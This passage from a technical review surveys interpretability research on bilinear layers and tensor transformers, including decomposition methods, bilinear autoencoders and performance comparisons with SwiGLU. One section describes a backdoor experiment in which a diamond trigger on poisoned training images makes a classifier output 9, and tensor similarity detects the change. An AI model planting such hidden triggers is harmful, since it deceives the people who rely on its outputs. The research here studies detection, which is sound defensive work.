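This gave a readable result for a two-layer digit classifier. Each digit usually had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvector in the second layer. For the digit 6, sharp strokes specific to a 6 activated the positive eigenvector, while vague 6-like shapes contributed to the negative one. The researchers suggest that the negative eigenvector lowers the score of images that only roughly resemble a 6.

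The number of eigenvectors multiplies with every layer. At 512 dimensions, six layers would give 512⁶, or about 18 quadrillion, for each output. Pearce and colleagues thought the procedure was unlikely to be useful for very large models or for realistic ones with attention. Ordinary attention contains a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to one, and no polynomial can express a softmax exactly.

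Multiplying out the whole network into one polynomial is no easier. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree, so three layers give a polynomial of degree eight. With 256 inputs, the full tensor has 256⁸, or about 18 quintillion, entries for each output.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) shows how to analyse this tensor without building it. Its χ-nets are stacks of bilinear layers with a constant 1 added to the input. The full tensor of such a network is a tree of small tensors in which every copy of a layer is identical, so each layer needs to be stored only once.

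Their algorithm first rewrites each layer using directions at right angles to each other and moves the remainder into the next layer, which doesn't change what the network computes. For each connection between layers, it then calculates a small matrix that measures how much each hidden direction matters to the final output, taking the rest of the network into account. The matrix's eigenvectors are directions ranked by importance, and researchers can delete the lowest-ranked ones. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, but doubling the width of the layers multiplies it by 16.

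The researchers tried this on a three-layer network that classified SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with about 85% accuracy. They could delete about 70% of the hidden dimensions without any loss. When they decomposed each layer separately, the connections seemed to use between 83 and 229 dimensions, compared with 2 to 13 under the new algorithm, which analyses the network as a whole.

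The first two layers were almost linear, since multiplication by the constant made up about 90% of their interactions. This let Dooms and colleagues trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like typical digits. It also made the network an easy case, and they expect deeper models with complex interactions across layers to be harder to interpret. Their algorithm puts a limit on how much deletion can change the network's tensor, but they have not yet derived a limit on how much worse its predictions can get.

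### Comparing whole networks

Attention can fit the same framework if it has no softmax. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses bilinear attention, which multiplies two linear attention patterns instead of applying a softmax. A transformer with bilinear attention and bilinear MLP layers, often called a tensor transformer, can be analysed as one large polynomial.

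Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity between the full tensors of two such networks, after an averaging step that removes differences with no effect on the output. It equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor. In the version they use, it matches the average agreement between the networks' outputs on random Gaussian inputs, so it needs no dataset. The calculation goes through both networks one layer at a time. At each layer it produces a small matrix comparing their hidden units and uses that matrix for the next layer, so it never builds the full tensors.

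One test used a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model. The researchers put a small black diamond on 10% of the training images for a house-number classifier and labelled those images as 9s. The attack worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%, so ordinary performance figures did not reveal the backdoor.

They then measured how sharply each method separated copies of the network saved before the attack from copies saved after it. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation of 0.09. Tensor similarity gave 0.24 for the whole tensor and 0.43 for the part that produces the score for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but a defender would have to know the trigger already to do this.

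This is direct evidence that weights can reveal something a dataset misses, which Pearce and colleagues had hoped for but not tested in language models. But the evidence comes from a one-layer image classifier, and the method requires a copy of the network from before the attack. It points to the digit 9 without showing what the trigger looks like. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detection more thoroughly than they identify the responsible components. In their language experiment, tensor similarity separated the stages of training more clearly than other measures did. However, the model was a two-layer transformer with attention but no MLP layers, so the result provides little evidence about bilinear MLPs in language.

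### Dictionaries of quadratic features

Some of the same researchers have also used the bilinear form in dictionary learning. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) is motivated by the problem that SAE features are hard to study in isolation, because a feature's meaning can depend on which others are active. For example, a specific feature may activate in place of a general one on some inputs.

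In a bilinear autoencoder, the strength of each feature is a quadratic function of the activation vector, xᵀWx. Each dictionary entry is therefore a matrix W instead of a direction, and researchers can study it through its eigenvectors. These features can pick out curved shapes as well as straight lines. One feature arranged the first digits of years in a circle.

The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in x, rather than x itself. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, that makes over a million products. Training can avoid computing them because the squared error simplifies to

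fᵀ(BBᵀ)f − 2fᵀf + |x|⁴

Here f is the list of feature strengths, and each row of B holds one feature's coefficients. Computing BBᵀ requires only dot products between the encoder's weight vectors.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an ordinary language model. Features that combined several squared directions reconstructed its activations better than features with only one, and unrestricted quadratic features did better still. Five dimensions captured most of the combined features well, but the unrestricted features spread over far more, which makes them harder to understand.

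They also compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual features agreed by 15–50%, but the space the features covered together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. If the same is true of ordinary SAEs, the overall interaction between negation and sentiment might remain with a different dictionary, even if the particular features in the circuit did not.

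Bilinear autoencoders are practical because they work on existing models. But they learn from recorded activations, and they describe what a model represents without showing how its weights compute it. They also can't distinguish an activation x from −x. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests of the features to future work.

The PolySAE method makes a smaller change. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, it keeps the SAE's linear encoder and adds quadratic and cubic terms to the decoder, which requires about 3% more parameters on GPT-2 Small. The survey lists only three substantive works that use tensor methods to interpret language models, including PolySAE and bilinear MLPs.

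### What an advocate can do so far

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) cites early results suggesting that tensor networks could make searching for short and faithful explanations practical. Logan Riggs, one of the two senior researchers behind tensor similarity, was more cautious, writing in 2026 that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, so he could not present such models as a safe alternative. He still found it very hard to reverse-engineer one language task and some toy algorithmic tasks, despite the models' mathematical advantages. His admission is more credible because he wants other researchers to adopt these models.

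He continues mainly because tensor transformers are the easier case. He argues that if researchers can't solve a problem in these models, they are fundamentally confused about it, but the models are at least easy to analyse. He also notes that bilinear layers closely resemble the SwiGLU layers in models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, though he expects larger differences in attention.

He also doesn't think the most advanced models have to become tensor networks for the work to be useful. Researchers who could fully reverse-engineer a model might build narrow systems that reliably do one job, such as managing an electric grid, or learn about gene regulation from models trained on biological data.

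## What removing the activation function costs in performance

Riggs's reasons for studying tensor transformers would hold even if nobody deployed one. Pearce and colleagues made the bolder claim that bilinear layers are an "interpretable drop-in replacement" for ordinary MLP layers, with minimal loss of performance. Whether that is right depends on how much worse a model performs without its activation function, and on what is held constant in the comparison.

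### What to hold equal

The usual measure of performance is the loss, which some papers call log-perplexity. It is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. A gap of 0.01 in loss corresponds to a gap of about 1% in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so only the gaps within each test matter.

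An ordinary ReLU layer has two weight matrices and a gated layer has three, so researchers usually cut the gated layer's hidden width by a third to give both the same number of parameters. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers both have three matrices, so they can be compared with each other at the same width.

Researchers can compare two models with the same number of parameters by training them on the same amount of text or for the same number of hours. The first comparison measures how much each model learns from a given amount of text. The second also depends on how fast each model runs, which helps the bilinear model because it has no activation function to compute. A bilinear model can therefore do worse than the other model given the same text but match it given the same training time.

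### The early measurements

The bilinear layer was invented for language modeling, not interpretability. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, traces it to 2007 work by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton, and tested it as one of several gated layers. The models used the design of Google's T5 and learned to fill in missing stretches of web text. With equal parameters, computation and data, log-perplexity was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.648 for bilinear and 1.636 for SwiGLU.

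The bilinear layer got about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from multiplying two projections. It also beat the original GLU, which uses a sigmoid activation and scored 1.663. In shorter runs, which Shazeer repeated four times, the gap between bilinear and SwiGLU was larger than the variation between runs, so it is probably real. After further training on language tasks, the bilinear model scored 73.8 on the SuperGLUE benchmark, between ReLU at 72.8 and SwiGLU at 74.6. Shazeer had no explanation for why gated layers work well.

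A year later, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested dozens of changes to the transformer in models of about 223 million parameters, including the bilinear layer, which they call LiGLU. The losses were 1.838 for ReLU, 1.798 for bilinear and 1.789 for SwiGLU. This is the same order as in the earlier study, with a slightly smaller gap between bilinear and SwiGLU. When trained on English-to-German translation without any pretraining, the models scored 26.62 with ReLU, 26.53 with bilinear and 27.02 with SwiGLU. The 0.09 difference between bilinear and ReLU is very small, and the paper gives no spread for these scores.

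The second test is not fully independent of the first, because Shazeer worked on both and both used the T5 codebase. Fedus and colleagues themselves concluded that improvements to the transformer often fail to carry over to other codebases.

### Equal data and equal time

Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear, ReGLU (gated with ReLU) and SwiGLU versions of a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. After the same number of epochs (passes through the data), the loss was 1.337 for bilinear, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. With the same training time, the losses were almost identical, at 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336. The researchers conclude that bilinear layers have little disadvantage when data is abundant.

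The bilinear model must have completed each epoch about 6% faster. Pearce and colleagues warn that a better implementation could remove this advantage. For example, with a fused kernel, a graphics processor program that does several operations in one pass, the activation function would add almost nothing to the running time.

The speed advantage may also shrink in wider models, because the computation needed to multiply by a weight matrix grows with the square of the width, while that needed to apply the activation function grows only in proportion to it. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025), removing Swish from a single gated layer with the largest batch tested saved 6% of the time at a width of 512, the width of the TinyStories model, but under 2% at 2,048. In the 2021 tests, too, the bilinear model trained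 less than 2% faster than the SwiGLU one. If a bilinear model of that size still needed 6% more data, its extra speed would not make up the difference. The tie at equal time may therefore hold only for small models.

The table collects the results so far. Lower is better except for translation.

| Test | Held equal | ReLU | ReGLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in web text, 2020 | Parameters, data | 1.677 | 1.645 | 1.648 | 1.636 |
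| Filling gaps in web text, 2021 | Parameters, data | 1.838 | 1.803 | 1.798 | 1.789 |
| Translation score, 2021 | Parameters, data | 26.62 | 27.02 | 26.53 | 27.02 |
| TinyStories, 2024 | Parameters, data | – | 1.332 | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| TinyStories, 2024 | Parameters, time | – | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

Pearce and colleagues write that their result held at every size they tried, but they give no figures for the other sizes. They also don't report how the larger bilinear models from their SAE experiments compare with matching SwiGLU models.

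### Half a billion parameters

The largest comparison of models trained from scratch appears to be one by Logan Riggs, who trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with ordinary or bilinear attention. Riggs counted how many batches each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing only the SwiGLU layers with bilinear ones made almost no difference. The full tensor transformer, which has both bilinear MLP layers and bilinear attention, needed about 4% more data, nearly all of it because of the attention.

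This result is encouraging for bilinear MLPs, but the test was rough. In earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 Small, the tensor variants did much worse. Riggs doubts that the difference means they improve with scale, because he had started from a codebase that others had tuned heavily for ordinary attention at that smaller size, so the settings probably favoured the standard model. A fair test would need a wider search over settings for each design.

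Bilinear attention also had about 10% more parameters. For a fairer baseline, Riggs tried differential attention, a published design that is supposed to need fewer parameters or less data than standard attention. It did about 100% worse in his setup, but he could not rule out a bug or poor settings.

Speed is uncertain as well. Ordinary attention ran faster because it has a highly optimised kernel, but Riggs ignored this difference by treating all steps as equally fast. Bilinear attention could be faster on long texts, because its computation can be arranged to grow in proportion to the text's length, whereas that of ordinary attention grows with the square of the length. For attention heads of 128 dimensions, bilinear attention needs less computation beyond about 16,000 tokens. However, it can produce a smaller range of attention patterns. Overall, Riggs estimated that bilinear attention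 was between 15% worse and 10% better than ordinary attention. He later described tensor transformers as, conservatively, 90% as efficient as normal ones.

### Why small gaps may matter more in large models

On TinyStories, a gap of about 1% in loss was equivalent to 6% of the training data. The same gap can matter much more in a large model, where further improvements take far more computation. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, an ungated activation function, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's lead grew with model size, reaching 1% of the training loss. The paper estimates that this could make pretraining about 20–25% faster, although SwiGLU took up to 5% longer to run.

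This test didn't include bilinear layers, which share SwiGLU's multiplication and might keep pace with it, but the result is a reason not to assume that a gap measured at 30 million parameters will stay small. Still, a somewhat higher loss doesn't rule a layer out. The experiments mostly used squared ReLU because they followed the architecture of Nemotron-3, Nvidia's family of language models.

### Converting a model that already exists

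A developer might avoid the cost of a new pretraining run by converting a finished model. Pearce and colleagues found a simple way to do this with SwiGLU. The Swish function is

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

where β is usually 1. When β is 0, the sigmoid equals ½ for every input, so Swish just halves x. The layer is then exactly bilinear, with one of its weight matrices halved. Lowering β gradually gives the other weights time to adjust.

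The researchers tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, which had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. They also trained a control model on the same 400 million tokens with β unchanged, because the new text differed from TinyLlama's original data and would have affected the loss anyway. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the control's, or about 5% in perplexity, and the gap was still narrowing.

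A penalty of 0.05 is about three times the gap on TinyStories, though the losses come from different data. But the conversion used only about 0.013% as many tokens as the original pretraining, on a single graphics card, and the researchers tried only one schedule. They expected a better schedule and longer training to reduce the penalty. The paper doesn't report benchmark scores for the converted model. It also doesn't analyze the model's eigenvectors, so it's unclear whether the weights became any easier to interpret.

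The 2026 survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* states that a model with SwiGLU layers has to be pretrained from scratch to become bilinear. The TinyLlama experiment contradicts this in principle, but the survey may still be right in practice for developers who can't accept a loss in performance, since nobody has yet shown a conversion without one.

Converting some layers to bilinear ones might hurt performance less than converting others. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced single MLP layers of older models with linear maps. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by only 1.6–2.5%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was under 4% for most middle layers but 513% for the first layer. A sufficiently wide bilinear layer with biases can reproduce any linear map, so it should be able to do at least as well in the layers where the increase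 was small.

Performance can suffer more when several layers change together. Balogh replaced four layers of GPT-2 Medium with linear ones and fine-tuned the model, which improved its perplexity by 10.2%. But fine-tuning the unaltered model improved it by 14.8%, so the linear layers probably limited the improvement.

### Approximating the layer instead

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and study a quadratic approximation of its layers. This loses no performance, but the explanation is no longer exact. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the polynomial with the smallest average squared error, assuming Gaussian inputs. Each hidden unit's total input is then also Gaussian, which reduces the problem to integrals over one variable.

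A single ReLU unit shows what the method gains and loses. If its input z has mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic approximation is about

0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z²

For a ReLU unit with standard normal input z, the best quadratic approximation explains about 97% of the variance in the output, compared with 73% for the best straight line. But the fit is good only for typical inputs. At z = −10, the ReLU outputs 0 and the approximation gives about 15. A bilinear layer avoids this problem because it needs no approximation.

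Belrose and Rigg found that quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits. They measured this on artificial data that imitates the digits. The full closed-form calculation was too large even for these small images, so they started from a simpler solution and improved it by training on artificial samples. The experiment therefore required a model of the data, though it didn't require recorded activations.

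Belrose and Rigg also tested whether an approximation captures what the original network uses. When they removed the linear approximation's four most important directions from the images, the ReLU network's accuracy fell below 50%. Removing ten of the 784 dimensions reduced it to chance, although people could still read the digits. This is good causal evidence that the approximation captures what a digit classifier uses. Belrose and Rigg suggest applying the method to transformers but did not test it on them. They think the method can do little alone if a layer's best quadratic approximation is poor, because higher-degree approximations need too much memory.

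Abohwo and Mosen try a compromise between bilinear layers and SwiGLU. They add back an activation function, Signed Quadratic Shrink, which is nearly linear for small inputs and flattens out for large ones. With their settings, it is approximately x/(1 + 0.5|x|), so an input of 2 becomes about 1 and an input of 10 becomes about 1.7.

In a four-layer TinyStories model, Abohwo and Mosen's new function had a final loss of 1.902, compared with 1.904 for SwiGLU and 1.907 for the bilinear layer. These gaps are tiny, and the paper reports no repeated runs of this comparison. The differences were clearer on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was 84.6% for the bilinear layer, 86.2% for the new function and 86.8% for SwiGLU. On the image tasks, the paper's table shows lower losses for SwiGLU and for a gated layer with the GELU activation function than for the new function, although Abohwo and Mosen write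 that theirs had the lowest loss.

The weights of a layer with an activation function can still be decomposed as if the function weren't there. The top eigenvectors closely resemble those of a bilinear layer, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95 for the most important ones. But the layer no longer computes the polynomial that the eigenvectors describe, and the paper doesn't measure the error. Adding the activation function recovers some performance but gives up the exactness that made bilinear layers attractive.

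### How far "drop-in replacement" is right

A developer only has to delete the activation function from a SwiGLU layer to make it bilinear. In models of up to half a billion parameters, the bilinear layer usually beats an ordinary ReLU layer and comes close to SwiGLU. The loss in performance is hardly a reason to avoid it when training a small language model for research.

The phrase is too strong for a model that has already been trained, since the one reported conversion needed further training and still left a performance penalty. The claim is also unproven for leading models, which are far larger than any tested. The evidence is mostly pretraining loss and a few older language benchmarks, which are poor measures of long reasoning or work as an agent. Later research on tensor networks has not provided the missing evidence. The language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used to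 test tensor similarity had only about 2.9 million parameters.

The full loss in performance may be larger than the measured loss, which covers only the removal of the activation function. It leaves out any extra training steps that make the weights readable, such as adding noise, as was done for the digit classifiers. Nobody has measured how much similar steps would reduce a language model's performance. Riggs expects that training tensor networks specifically to be interpretable would reduce their capabilities further.

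Finding out whether the performance gap grows with model size would require comparing matched bilinear and SwiGLU models at several sizes. Riggs would like a few people to do this, but he thinks interpreting the models should come first, and he estimates that only four or five people work on bilinear models full time.
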